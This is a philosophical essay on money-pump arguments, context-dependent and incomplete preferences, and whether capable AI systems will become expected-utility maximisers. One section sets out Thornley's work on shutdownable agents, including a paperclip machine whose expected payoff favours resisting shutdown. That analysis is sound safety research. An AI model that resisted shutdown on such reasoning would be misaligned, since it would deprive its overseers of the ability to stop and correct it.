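"Context A holds and I have tea" and "context B holds and I have coffee" are different propositions. "Context A holds and I have tea, and context B holds instead" is a contradiction, so the theory doesn't require anyone to rank it. Mr Smith has to consider "my wife survives and I have $100" and "my wife dies and I have $100", but no proposition in which she both survives and dies.

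The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is the average of the values of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true,

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

When the context is unknown, the desirability of tea is thus the average of its desirability in A and in B, weighted by how likely each context is given that the agent has tea. Michael Titelbaum's chapter *Decision Theory* presents the theory as an improvement on Savage's because it also applies where the states depend on what the agent does. The case of the woman who can decline an invitation is an example, since declining makes her less likely to end up at a funeral.

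The theory derives the weights and values of contexts from the agent's preferences about the contexts themselves. The agent ranks "A and tea" against "B and coffee", and also ranks context A against context B. Mr Smith, for example, can say that he would welcome news of his wife's survival, even though it isn't something he can choose. An agent without such comparisons violates Jeffrey's version of completeness.

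In exchange, the theory gives up the unique probabilities that Savage claimed. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then, for any constant k that keeps 1 + kV(X) above zero for every proposition X, the functions

P′(X) = P(X)(1 + kV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + kV(X))

produce exactly the same ranking as P and V. Suppose A and B each have probability ½, with desirabilities 1 and −1. With k = ½, the probability of A becomes ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 and that of B becomes ½ × 0.5 = 0.25, while their desirabilities become about 0.67 and −2. A is still good news, B is still bad news, and the average is still 0. An agent that is confident of getting the context it likes, and thinks the other one terrible, ranks propositions in the same way as an agent that thinks the two equally likely and minds less.

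This loss is limited, because the factor 1 + kV(X) is the same for any two propositions that the agent would welcome equally, so the ranking fixes their relative probabilities. If propositions can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, k has to be 0, and the probabilities are unique. Otherwise, the philosopher James Joyce's remedy is to have the agent also rank propositions by how likely it thinks they are. Like Karni and Schmeidler's second ranking, this ranking provides information about the agent that its choices among ordinary acts don't.

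Ranking acts by how welcome the news of them would be can favor an act that is a sign of something good but doesn't cause it. A man who sleeps late only on holidays, and who wakes up unsure what day it is, would be glad to learn that he is going to sleep late because this suggests a holiday, but sleeping late doesn't turn a workday into a holiday. Critics have pressed this objection with Newcomb's problem, in which choosing a small extra reward is a sign, but not a cause, of having missed a large one. The objection is especially relevant to an agent with context-dependent preferences, because its acts are often good evidence of which context it is in.

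### A money pump that needs one ranking in every state

One extension of the money-pump argument also assumes that an agent ranks results the same way in different states. The classic pump exploits a cycle of strict preferences, but transitivity also rules out other patterns. For example, an agent who notices only large differences may be indifferent between a and b and between b and c, yet prefer a to c. The classic pump can't exploit this agent, who has only one strict preference among the three options.

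In a 2010 article, Gustafsson proposed turning this pattern into a cycle by offering bets on three events, exactly one of which will happen. The options are arranged as follows.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | a | b | c |
| Bet 2 | b | c | a |
| Bet 3 | c | a | b |

The agent is indifferent between bets 1 and 2 in events 1 and 2, but in event 3 it prefers bet 2's outcome, a, to bet 1's, c. Gustafsson uses a dominance principle: if one bet is at least as good as another in every event, and strictly better in some event with positive probability, the agent strictly prefers it. So the agent prefers bet 2 to bet 1. By the same reasoning, it prefers bet 3 to bet 2 because of event 2, and bet 1 to bet 3 because of event 1. These preferences form a cycle, and a trader can charge the agent for trading around it.

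Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that the agent may rank a, b and c differently in different events. In his example, a rock climber is choosing between Mont Blanc (a, 4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (b, 4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (c, 4,061 metres), and the events are that his fitness a year from now is excellent, mediocre or fair. If it is excellent, he will find all three climbs equally dull, and if it is mediocre, equally horrible. He will care which he does only if it is fair, and then he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between either of them and Monte Rosa.

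If the climber's fitness is excellent in event 1, mediocre in event 2 and fair in event 3, he has no preference among the bets in events 1 and 2. In event 3 he prefers bet 2 to bet 1 and is indifferent between each of them and bet 3. His preferences among the bets do not form a cycle and only repeat his original pattern. Mongin shows that Gustafsson's argument needs at least three strict preferences, counted across all the events, and the climber has only one.

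Mongin argues that replacing the climber's fitness with a roulette wheel that has red, blue and green areas doesn't remove the uncertainty about fitness. There are then nine states, one for each pairing of fitness and colour, and the climber has no definite preference given "red", since red could come with any level of fitness.

But the trader can use all nine states and make the bets pay according to colour alone, so that bet 1 gives Mont Blanc on red, Monte Rosa on blue and Gran Paradiso on green, whatever the climber's fitness. When his fitness is excellent or mediocre, he is indifferent between the bets. When it is fair, he prefers bet 2 to bet 1 if the wheel stops on green, bet 3 to bet 2 if it stops on blue, and bet 1 to bet 3 if it stops on red, and is otherwise indifferent. Each of these comparisons satisfies the dominance principle across the nine states, so the cycle returns. The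 climber now has the three strict preferences that Mongin's condition requires.

Mongin's objection is stronger for another of his agents, who is superstitious about the colours on the wheel, but the trader could use a plain die instead. The pump fails only if the agent cares about the result of every available chance device, or is convinced that one of the three events can't happen. Mongin calls the argument restricted in scope but "by no means invalid", and the restriction is slight because most people don't care how a die lands.

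## What an agent must settle to avoid losses, and what it may keep

The woman who jokes at parties and keeps quiet at funerals may never have decided how much a good joke counts against a respectful silence. She loses nothing by leaving this unsettled if what she does at a party doesn't affect what she can do at a funeral, and she has no say in which she attends. The value of her plans is Σ p_c [a_c u_c(x_c) + b_c], and under these conditions each result x_c appears in only one term. Improving her result in one context therefore raises the total for any positive weights a_c, so she does as well as she can by maximising each u_c separately.

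Few contexts are this separate, because people carry the same money, time and energy from one to the next. The missing comparisons can then lead to losses.

### Fruit for two contexts

In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and trades her way down to 5 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky uses her trades to illustrate the claim that if no set of relative values fits all of a person's trades, the person could have ended with more of some fruit and no less of any other.

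Alice bought two oranges at 4 apples each and sold two for 2 and 3 apples, which can be reasonable if the trades belong to different contexts. Suppose she has set aside 8 apples and 1 orange to eat in context A, and 2 oranges to eat in context B. An orange is worth slightly more than 4 apples to her in A and slightly less than 2 in B, so she trades her 8 apples for 2 oranges in A and sells her 2 oranges for 5 apples in B. Each trade improves what she eats in that context, and her ranking of context-and-fruit pairs never changes.

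She has still lost 3 apples. She began with 8 apples and 3 oranges in all, and she eats 3 oranges in A and 5 apples in B. If she had moved B's oranges to A and A's apples to B, she would have eaten 3 oranges in A and 8 apples in B. She is better off than if she had never traded, so this isn't a money pump. But her course is dominated, because she traded with strangers in each context instead of moving her own fruit between them.

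To avoid the loss, she has to move fruit between contexts, but she can go on liking oranges more in A than in B. Say that an orange is worth 4 apples to her in A and 2 in B. If she moves one orange from B to A and three apples from A to B, she gains the equivalent of one apple in each context. She can repeat this until A has no apples left to send or B has no oranges. If she tires of oranges as she eats more of them, she may stop earlier, when another orange is worth the same number of apples in both contexts.

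Any price between 2 and 4 apples leaves her better off in both contexts. At 3 apples she gains equally in each, while at 2.1 nearly all the gain is in A. Avoiding waste gives her no reason to choose one of these prices over another. To choose, she needs an exchange rate between contexts, which is how much satisfaction in one she would give up for a unit of satisfaction in the other.

### Dividing a budget

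Robert, Yudkowsky's hospital administrator, has the same problem when he cares about two groups of patients. Suppose he gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children in one department, and gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people in another. If he makes the second choice twice, he has saved 4 fewer old people and no more children. If he avoids this kind of waste, an observer can describe him as valuing a child at some fixed number of old people, but 3 and 30 would both avoid it equally well.

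Two contexts can compete for a budget in the same way. Suppose that an agent has 100 units of money to divide between A and B, that both contexts will occur, and that spending x units in a context gives satisfaction √x there, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With weights a_A and a_B, the agent maximises

a_A √x + a_B √(100 − x).

At the best split, one more unit would add the same amount to either term, so a_A/√x = a_B/√(100 − x). Squaring gives x/(100 − x) = (a_A/a_B)². The split is 50/50 with equal weights and 80/20 with weights of 2 to 1.

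The weights can also be calculated from the split. A split of 64/36 fits weights of 4 to 3, and in general a split of x to 100 − x fits weights of √x to √(100 − x). Every split that spends all the money is efficient, because the agent can't do better in one context without doing worse in the other. An observer can therefore always find weights that fit an agent that wastes nothing, but efficiency doesn't determine those weights, since an agent that spends 99 units in A and 1 in the other context is as efficient as one that divides the money evenly.

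The weights constrain the agent only when it makes more than one such decision. Suppose it also has 100 units of time, and its satisfaction in each context is √money + √time. It splits the money 80/20 in favour of A and the time 80/20 in favour of B. Either split would be efficient if it were the only one. But together they give the agent √80 + √20, or about 13.4, in each context, while even splits of both would give it √50 + √50, or about 14.1. It does worse in both contexts because it weighted them differently for money and for time. To avoid this, it must use the same relative weights in every decision about something the contexts share, but it can choose any weights it likes.

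An undominated plan is guaranteed to fit some set of weights only under a convexity condition. Each available plan can be plotted as a point, with satisfaction in A on one axis and satisfaction in B on the other. These points, together with every point that is no better than one of them in either context, must form a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. If they do, then for every undominated plan there are weights, none negative and not all zero, under which no other plan has a higher weighted sum.

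If the set of achievable outcomes is not convex, an agent can choose an undominated plan that does not maximise any weighted sum of its satisfaction across contexts. Suppose there are only three plans, which give satisfaction of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in two contexts. No plan dominates (4, 4), but with weights w and 1 − w it scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. If the agent can toss a coin to choose between the other two plans and cares only about expected satisfaction in each context, (4, 4) is dominated, because the coin toss gives (5, 5). Convexity is therefore easy to satisfy for an agent that can randomise or that makes many small choices. It can fail for an agent that faces a few large choices and gains nothing from randomising.

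### When the agent can influence the context

So far the values b_c, which measure how good it is simply to be in context c, have made no difference because the agent couldn't affect which context arose. Let V_c be the most the agent can get in context c, including b_c. If it can move probability Δ from context A to context B, it will give up as much as Δ(V_B − V_A) to do so. If V_A is larger, it will give something up to prevent the move. With the numbers from the previous section, the woman can get 6 at a party and −6 at a funeral, so she would give up as much as 1.2 units to move ten percentage points of probability from a funeral to a party.

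An agent that can compare all its contexts is indifferent to which one it is in only if their values are exactly equal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) considers this problem for artificial agents that people may want to shut down, where the contexts are the different lengths of time an agent might run. If an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, a small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however much one of them improves. He credits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues with the observation that the same idea could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them.

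Thornley then argues that a competent agent of this kind won't give anything up to move probability from one length to another. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. If you have no preference among the flavours, you keep the dollar. From this principle he derives a condition he calls Neutrality. When two prospects give some chance to each of the same lengths, the agent compares them length by length. If one is at least as good for every length and better for some, the agent chooses it.

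In his example, a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of a short run with 1 paperclip and a 10 per cent chance of a longer run with 3. Resisting uses up a paperclip, so if it resists, it has a 10 per cent chance of a short run with none and a 90 per cent chance of a longer run with 2. Resisting gives 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown gives 1.2, so a machine that maximised the average would resist. The neutral machine compares 1 with 0 for the short run and 3 with 2 for the longer one, so it allows shutdown.

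A neutral agent never has to settle b_c, but it also does nothing to reach a better context. If Mr Smith were neutral between his wife's surviving her operation and her dying, he wouldn't pay a dollar for a better surgeon, because whether she lived or died he would be a dollar richer for not having paid. Thornley discusses a similar case from Joyce, in which a shady character asks you for $10 to protect your car. Whether or not your windshield gets smashed, you would rather not have paid, yet you should pay, since paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning against paying fails only because you prefer an intact windshield and $10 less to a smashed one, and his agent has no such preference. He is right about his agent, but that makes neutrality suitable only for contexts the agent has no business choosing between, and it would be monstrous in Mr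 Smith's case.

### Ending the voucher conflict

Each agent above had a fixed ranking with some comparisons missing. The voucher holder's ranking changes with context, so it pays to swap its coffee for tea at ten, in context A, and pays again to swap back at eleven, in context B. To stop losing credits, it has to change how it chooses, which it can do in at least five ways. The table shows what it would drink at noon under each, assuming context B lasts until then.

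| Way of choosing | If it starts with coffee | If it starts with tea | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights on both rankings | Coffee, nothing spent | Tea, nothing spent | Acting fully on what it wants at the time |
| The context at noon decides | Coffee, nothing spent | Coffee, 1 spent | Any say in A over what happens in B |
| A's ranking takes over | Tea, 1 spent | Tea, nothing spent | Whatever it wanted only in B |
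| Trade only if both rankings agree | Coffee, nothing spent | Tea, nothing spent | Gains that start with a disputed trade |
| No trades that outlast the context | Coffee, nothing spent | Coffee, 1 spent | Buying and planning ahead |

With fixed weights, the agent judges every future by the same mixture of its two rankings, whichever context it is in. If A's ranking has weight w and B's has 1 − w, tea is worth 3w − 3(1 − w) = 6w − 3 credits more than coffee. The agent pays a credit to change coffee for tea only if w is above two thirds, and pays to change tea for coffee only if w is below one third, so it never does both. However, it acts on a compromise that it wouldn't choose in either context. It also needs a common unit to mix the rankings. Credits work for the voucher holder because a credit is worth the same in A and B. Where the contexts share no such unit, the agent has to decide how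 to scale the rankings before a weight means anything.

If the context at noon determines the agent's ranking, the shifting ranking becomes a conditional preference, because at both ten and eleven the agent prefers coffee if it will be in B at noon. This rule suits people who simply like different things at different times. It doesn't suit a man who hands over his car keys at six because he distrusts what he will want at midnight, since his preference at midnight would then determine whether he drives. The rule also doesn't settle tradeoffs between contexts, such as whether to buy an expensive lunch in A with credits the agent will want in B. For those, the agent still needs an exchange rate between what it values in A and what it values in B.

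Replacing either ranking with the other stops the losses, so their stopping is no evidence that the agent kept the better ranking. Replacement can also discard far more than necessary. The two rankings conflict only over the drink at noon, but if A's ranking replaces B's entirely, the agent loses all its other tastes in B, including those that never cost it a credit. It could instead use A's ranking for noon drinks and keep the rest of B's.

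An agent that avoids trades that outlast the current context refuses the swap at ten, because it won't drink the tea until noon. In the table it ends up with the same drinks as an agent that lets the noon context decide, but the two behave differently when prices change. Suppose each starts with tea, and a swap to coffee costs half a credit at ten and a whole credit at eleven. The agent that lets the noon context decide buys the coffee at ten, while the agent that avoids lasting trades waits and pays double. Avoiding lasting trades also prevents an agent from saving, or from moving oranges from one context to another as Alice should have done. Because credits outlast every context, such an agent needs a fixed allowance of them for each context. An allowance of money alone can't be inefficient if the agent spends it all, but separate allowances of money and time can be, as the 80/20 splits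 were.

### Trading only when every ranking agrees

An agent that trades only when both rankings agree never has to decide how they compare. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) presents this as a general model of agents that lack some preferences. Its example is an agent that prefers whichever pizza topping it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. Traders cannot exploit this behaviour, even though no utility function over toppings fits it. Wentworth describes the agent as a committee of two "subagents", one that wants pepperoni and one that wants mushroom, which makes a change only if neither objects. He argues that such a committee, with enough members, can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options.

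The model also covers agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present situation. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two states, one for each route, just as Broome distinguished Maurice's staying at home by which alternative he had. The committee then has no preference between the two versions of New York, and needs none, because nobody can move directly between them.

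Wentworth left the case of uncertainty open. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, had already proved something close to what Wentworth needed for choices made at a single time. Nau dropped completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms, which, like Savage's, cover acts with uncertain results. The remaining axioms give a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one, and the value of a result may depend on the state. The expected utilities in this set correspond to the members of the committee.

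Unanimity keeps the agent from paying for nothing, but it can also make the agent miss a free gain. Suppose the vendor will swap coffee for tea at ten without charge, and tea for coffee with a pastry at eleven. Both of the agent's rankings put coffee with a pastry above plain coffee. But B's ranking puts tea below coffee, so the agent refuses the swap at ten and never gets the pastry.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell use this weakness to argue against Wentworth's earlier view. In their example, John and David share a pizza. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another and accept only when both prefer the new one. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to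 swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they have mushroom and are never offered pepperoni for it directly, they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. With some probability John gives up his veto on going from mushroom to anchovy, and with some other probability David gives up his on going from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as they would without the contract. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, the pair has one complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. They argue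 that such an agent gains by filling in its missing preferences, with some randomness, until it is a utility maximiser.

They offer this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous one, and list several problems with it. John and David ignore the future when they trade but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. They must also agree on how likely each offer is, since otherwise there may be no probabilities acceptable to both. The argument works best when a designer who looks ahead chooses the preferences of an agent that does not look ahead.

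### Remembering what one has turned down

John and David do badly partly because they compare each new pizza only with the one they have. Thornley's rule for agents with missing preferences also considers past options: the agent never settles for anything it ranks below an option it has turned down. The woman with two job offers can give up the job near her family for the job abroad, but she can't then swap the job abroad for the job near her family at a lower salary. In a forward-looking version of the rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something it prefers, and chooses freely among the rest. An agent that knows about the pastry accepts the tea at ten and gets its coffee and pastry at eleven, without deciding whether it prefers tea or coffee. But it needs to know what offers are coming, or at least how likely they are.

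Gustafsson's principle that only the options still ahead count would rule this out. Thornley answers that it hardly matters whether artificial agents are irrational in that sense, as long as they can make a plan and stick to it, which they clearly can.

The rule doesn't require the woman to give up anything she prefers, because she never preferred the lower-paid job near her family to the job abroad. But once the voucher holder has taken the tea, the rule forbids it to go back to coffee, so like the plan-keeper it must turn down a swap that it wants at eleven. Following the rule without a sense of sacrifice would require a larger change than the phrase "missing preferences" suggests. The voucher holder would have to stop treating its ranking at the moment as its preferences, and count as its preferences only what the two rankings agree on.

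Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of this approach. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His rule for choosing builds on one by the philosopher Richard Bradley. The agent first discards every option it ranks below another available one. It then discards any option it ranks as exactly equal to a discarded one, and repeats this step until there are no more options to discard. Petersen adds that the agent must not pick a surviving plan that it earlier ranked below another surviving plan.

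The agent only has to avoid cycles of "at least as good as" in which at least one step is a strict preference. Its preferences don't even have to be transitive. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that rationality requires no more than avoiding such cycles.

Petersen proves that an agent following his rule is invulnerable when it knows every offer in advance, whether it picks the best plan afresh at each step or reasons backwards from the last choice. When the agent is uncertain about future events, reasoning backwards still works, and so does picking afresh as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The clause he adds to Bradley's original rule matters, because he shows that an agent that reasons backwards with the original can miss a sure gain. These results answer the claim that missing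 preferences must lead to dominated choices. But some of the proofs assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so they apply to the voucher holder only after it has adopted the common ground of its two rankings.

Even if the agent loses nothing, it could gradually become less free to choose, since each option it turns down rules out others later. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent has taken account of everything that might come up. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay all along.

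Options that the agent never imagined, however, can leave it bound by an earlier choice. Petersen shows that this constraint has a limit when the agent's preferences are transitive and chance events play no part. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes, it can always still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, an agent that can't compare any coffee with any tea will always be free to choose between the best coffee and the best tea.

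Wentworth objected in the comments that the agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the trammelling has happened all at once. Petersen replied that if the agent faced the same options again it might choose differently, which an agent with a strict preference would not do. They agree that the agent wastes nothing. Wentworth's objection is strongest for an agent whose first plan covers its whole future, because it never gets a second chance to choose. Even then, the plan can have the agent joke at parties and keep quiet at funerals, but it fixes how the agent divides the things its contexts share.

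### Two boxes

Uncertainty makes "what every ranking agrees on" ambiguous. Suppose the vendor tosses a coin. On heads he puts a coffee voucher in the left box and a tea voucher in the right, and on tails he does the reverse. Then he adds a credit to the left box. If the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between coffee with a credit and tea. If it landed tails, the agent is choosing between tea with a credit and coffee. Its rankings disagree in both cases, so whichever way the coin fell, the agent has no preference for the left box. Yet the two boxes offer equal chances of coffee and tea, and only the left one has a credit in it.

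Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, considers the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory for agents with missing preferences must violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. In the boxes example, the left box with the credit is better than the left box without it, which is exactly as good as the right box. By transitivity, the agent should therefore prefer the left box with the credit to the right box, but the principle forbids this because the right box never does worse. Doody thinks the money pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness, so an agent that follows this principle to keep its missing preferences ends up with a worse problem than the one it started with.

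Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, deny that an agent may treat the right box as no worse. On their view, an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes better, so it must take the left box. The voucher holder can do so without resolving the conflict between its rankings, provided that it uses each ranking to compare the boxes as wholes, not separately for each result of the coin flip. By A's ranking, with tea worth 3 and coffee 0, the left box is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 and the right box ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. B's ranking gives the same figures, so both rankings favour the left box.

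## How strongly losses push an agent to change

The voucher holder can stop losing credits in several ways, or it can keep trading and accept the losses. Its choice depends on whether the losses give it a reason to change and whether they are large enough to be worth preventing.

### Does a loss give a reason to change?

Katja Grace points out in the AI Impacts article on coherence arguments that an agent caught in a money pump might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good. The diner who lost a penny and got back her original mushroom slice, for example, liked each of the three trades she made.

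Inconsistent prices raise the same difficulty. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can sell one apple for $2 and buy two at $1 each, doubling its apples through trades it was indifferent to. It can also make the trades in reverse and halve its apples. If it accepts all of these indifferences, one apple is worth the same to it as two or four, so having fewer apples isn't a loss by its own preferences. Those preferences then give it no more reason to become more consistent than to become less consistent.

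Grace's doubt has less force against an agent whose ranking shifts. The diner's preferences conflict over the penny. When she compares them directly, she prefers mushroom to mushroom with a penny gone, but following her preferences around the circle gives the opposite ranking. The voucher holder has no such conflict, because both of its rankings count the wasted credits as a loss. But the loss gives it no reason to change the ranking it has at the time. By A's ranking, the mistake is swapping back at eleven, and by B's it is buying the tea at ten, so each ranking gives the agent a reason to change the other.

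The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once liked money-pump arguments but now doubts that they are very strong. He discusses them in an essay about people who believe there are no objective moral truths and may wonder why their values should be consistent. His main objection is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can avoid the pump only by acting against one of these real preferences. If she keeps A instead of trading it for C, she acts against her preference for C over A, and stopping at B or C would go against another preference. She may care more about each of these preferences than about a dollar.

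This drawback is real, but trading doesn't remove it. When the trading ends, she still holds one of the three options and prefers another, and she has a dollar less. She could act on all three preferences only by trading in a circle forever.

Carlsmith also objects that the argument assumes the kind of agent it is meant to create. An agent with inconsistent preferences has no utility function, so the argument's defenders can't tell her that she would get more utility by becoming consistent. If she had a utility function, she would already be consistent. She could become any of several consistent agents, but all of them want the extra dollar, so she can't use that to choose among them.

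He gives a case in which someone pays to go in a circle and it isn't clear that she did anything wrong. She would rather have a moderately happy child than no child, and would rather have no child than a very happy child and the bill for an expensive operation. But if her child could have the operation, she would feel obliged to pay for it. Believing that no such operation exists, she pays to become pregnant. She then learns that it does exist and pays to sign up. Finally, she learns that she isn't pregnant after all and pays to prevent the pregnancy. As with Maurice, one could remove the circle by counting having a child and refusing the operation as a separate outcome.

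Carlsmith thinks there are strong arguments for transitivity that don't depend on losses. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. She prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first lottery seems better. But she also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second seems better too. She can't choose each lottery over the other. This is a good reason to avoid cycles, and it applies even if she never meets a trader. It doesn't apply to the voucher holder, whose ranking is transitive at every moment.

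Defenders of money pumps often answer that an agent's openness to exploitation is "indicative, not constitutive" of its irrationality, as Levy (2014) puts it in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* before criticising the view. Gustafsson made this claim about cyclic preferences when he imagined the dean offering all three contracts at once. David Lewis had said something similar about Dutch books. There aren't many crooked bookmakers, and anyone who spots one can refuse to bet. For Lewis, the vulnerability matters because it shows that the agent has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

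Levy replies that someone's preferences between pairs of options don't determine what she prefers when all three are available. Offered home, Rome and the mountains together, Maurice may happily choose Rome, since nobody would think that cowardly. Levy's point is correct, but a person who relies on it has to let her preferences vary with the number of options, and that needs its own justification in a case without Maurice's excuse.

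Lewis's description fits the voucher holder, which values the same swap at plus 3 credits at ten o'clock and minus 3 at eleven, though it never holds both opinions at once. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the view that the requirements of rationality apply to an agent only at a single moment. What the agent should prefer or do now depends on its present state of mind, and it need not agree with its past or future self any more than with other people. On this view, the voucher holder makes no mistake at either hour. It also never had the option of choosing the whole series of trades, since at ten it could decide only what to do at ten.

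On Hedden's view, an agent is not irrational just because it can be pumped, but it still has an incentive to avoid the pump. A voucher holder with foresight refuses the first swap because of what it prefers at ten, and this reason doesn't depend on any duty to be consistent over time. At eleven, however, on Hedden's view, it has no reason to keep a plan it made at ten and no longer likes.

### What the pressure needs

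A loss that gives an agent a reason to change may still be too small to matter. AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold for possible losses to change an agent. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, which can be hard if it lies in the relations between many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become consistent and be able to alter its own preferences, though someone with power over it, such as its maker, might make the change instead. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but acts, "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

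For a shifting ranking to cause regular losses, the agent must also have a good that persists across contexts, and it must often meet someone or something that will trade with it in both. These losses can occur even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Grace gives the example of a company that goes through three chief executives who disagree about everything. The company wastes effort bringing in policies and then throwing them out.

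The repair must also cost less than the loss it prevents. Suppose the voucher holder is in A at ten and in B from eleven onwards on 250 days a year, and the vendor turns up on one day in fifty. The holder loses 2 credits on each of those 5 days, or 10 credits a year. It also picks a free drink every afternoon, in B. If A's taste for tea replaced B's taste for coffee, the holder would stop losing credits to the vendor, but it would pick tea 250 times a year. Each tea is worth 3 credits less than a coffee by B's original ranking, so the change would cost 750 credits a year. The holder could save the same 10 credits by refusing to swap vouchers before noon, and it would miss only the occasional good offer.

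Even if the vendor came every day, the agent would lose 500 credits, and it would still give up less by refusing the trades than by changing its preferences. Losses therefore push the agent to be careful about trades that outlast the context much more than they push it to give up what it likes in either context. The pressure is stronger where the contexts share money or time, because the agent can't refuse to divide these. Even then, the agent can keep wanting different things in each context as long as it uses a steady exchange rate between them.

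Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for people. Someone who suspects that her values are inconsistent can estimate how much she would gain by sorting them out, and compare this with the gains from practising public speaking or going for a jog. He thinks people who dismiss money pumps have often made a rough version of this comparison, and that strict cases of paying to go in a circle are rare in ordinary life.

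### Bales's three premises

How strongly losses push an agent to change matters most in the debate about artificial intelligence, where some writers have used money pumps to predict how future systems will behave. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) considers systems that are roughly as capable as humans across creative, scientific, economic and political tasks. He splits the argument that they will act as expected-utility maximisers into three premises and rejects all three.

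The first premise, which Bales calls exploitability, is that an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept trades that guarantee it a loss. He rejects it because nobody has found such a trade for agents that violate continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a fixed fee to remove an arbitrarily small chance of disaster, and he doubts that capable systems would avoid this. A system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay such fees. Yet it might refuse a swindler who promised it infinite value for £100, because it would have to consider whether this was the best use of the money, given that the swindler was probably lying.

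Bales thinks defenders could rescue the argument by using a mathematical model of choice without continuity, or by keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. He also suspects, unlike Thornley, that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour. The failure of this premise therefore weakens the argument only to a limited extent.

The second premise, avoidance, is that capable systems will not be exploitable. The reasoning is that people will work hard to make these systems competent, keep the best and drop the rest, and use AI to improve them further. If exploitability makes a system less competent, these efforts should remove it.

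Against this, Bales first points to successful institutions that are exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote. One director may rank X above Y above Z, another Y above Z above X, and a third Z above X above Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. In a democracy, a new government may rank the same policies differently from the old one. This is very like the voucher holder's problem, yet democracies still compete with other states. But as Bales recognises, they might survive because the losses are small or because elections have other benefits that make up for large ones. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

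He also argues that immunity to money pumps is worth less than it seems. An agent gains nothing from immunity to exploitation that never happens. To run a pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the means, such as access to a rare mineral if the preferences concern one. And an agent that satisfies every axiom can still lose its money to a fraudster, an investor who understands the market better, or a country that threatens it with force, so an adversary who fails with a money pump can try another method.

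Full immunity also has drawbacks. The effort spent on it could instead go into teaching the system about the stock market, which might protect it better. Maximising expected utility exactly, over detailed descriptions of the world, takes more computation than any real system can do, although a system could approximate it. Bales adds a drawback that arises when an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and removes the cycle by giving its successor a preference for A over C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which is a waste of money by the original system's preferences.

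Bales admits that an adversary who could read a system's source code might find it easier to exploit, which would make immunity more valuable. But his case against avoidance is persuasive as long as the premise demands immunity to every possible pump. It is less persuasive against protection in only the few situations where somebody is likely to try one, which would be much easier to achieve. He accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation pushes systems towards behaving more like expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Such systems could keep context-dependent preferences everywhere else.

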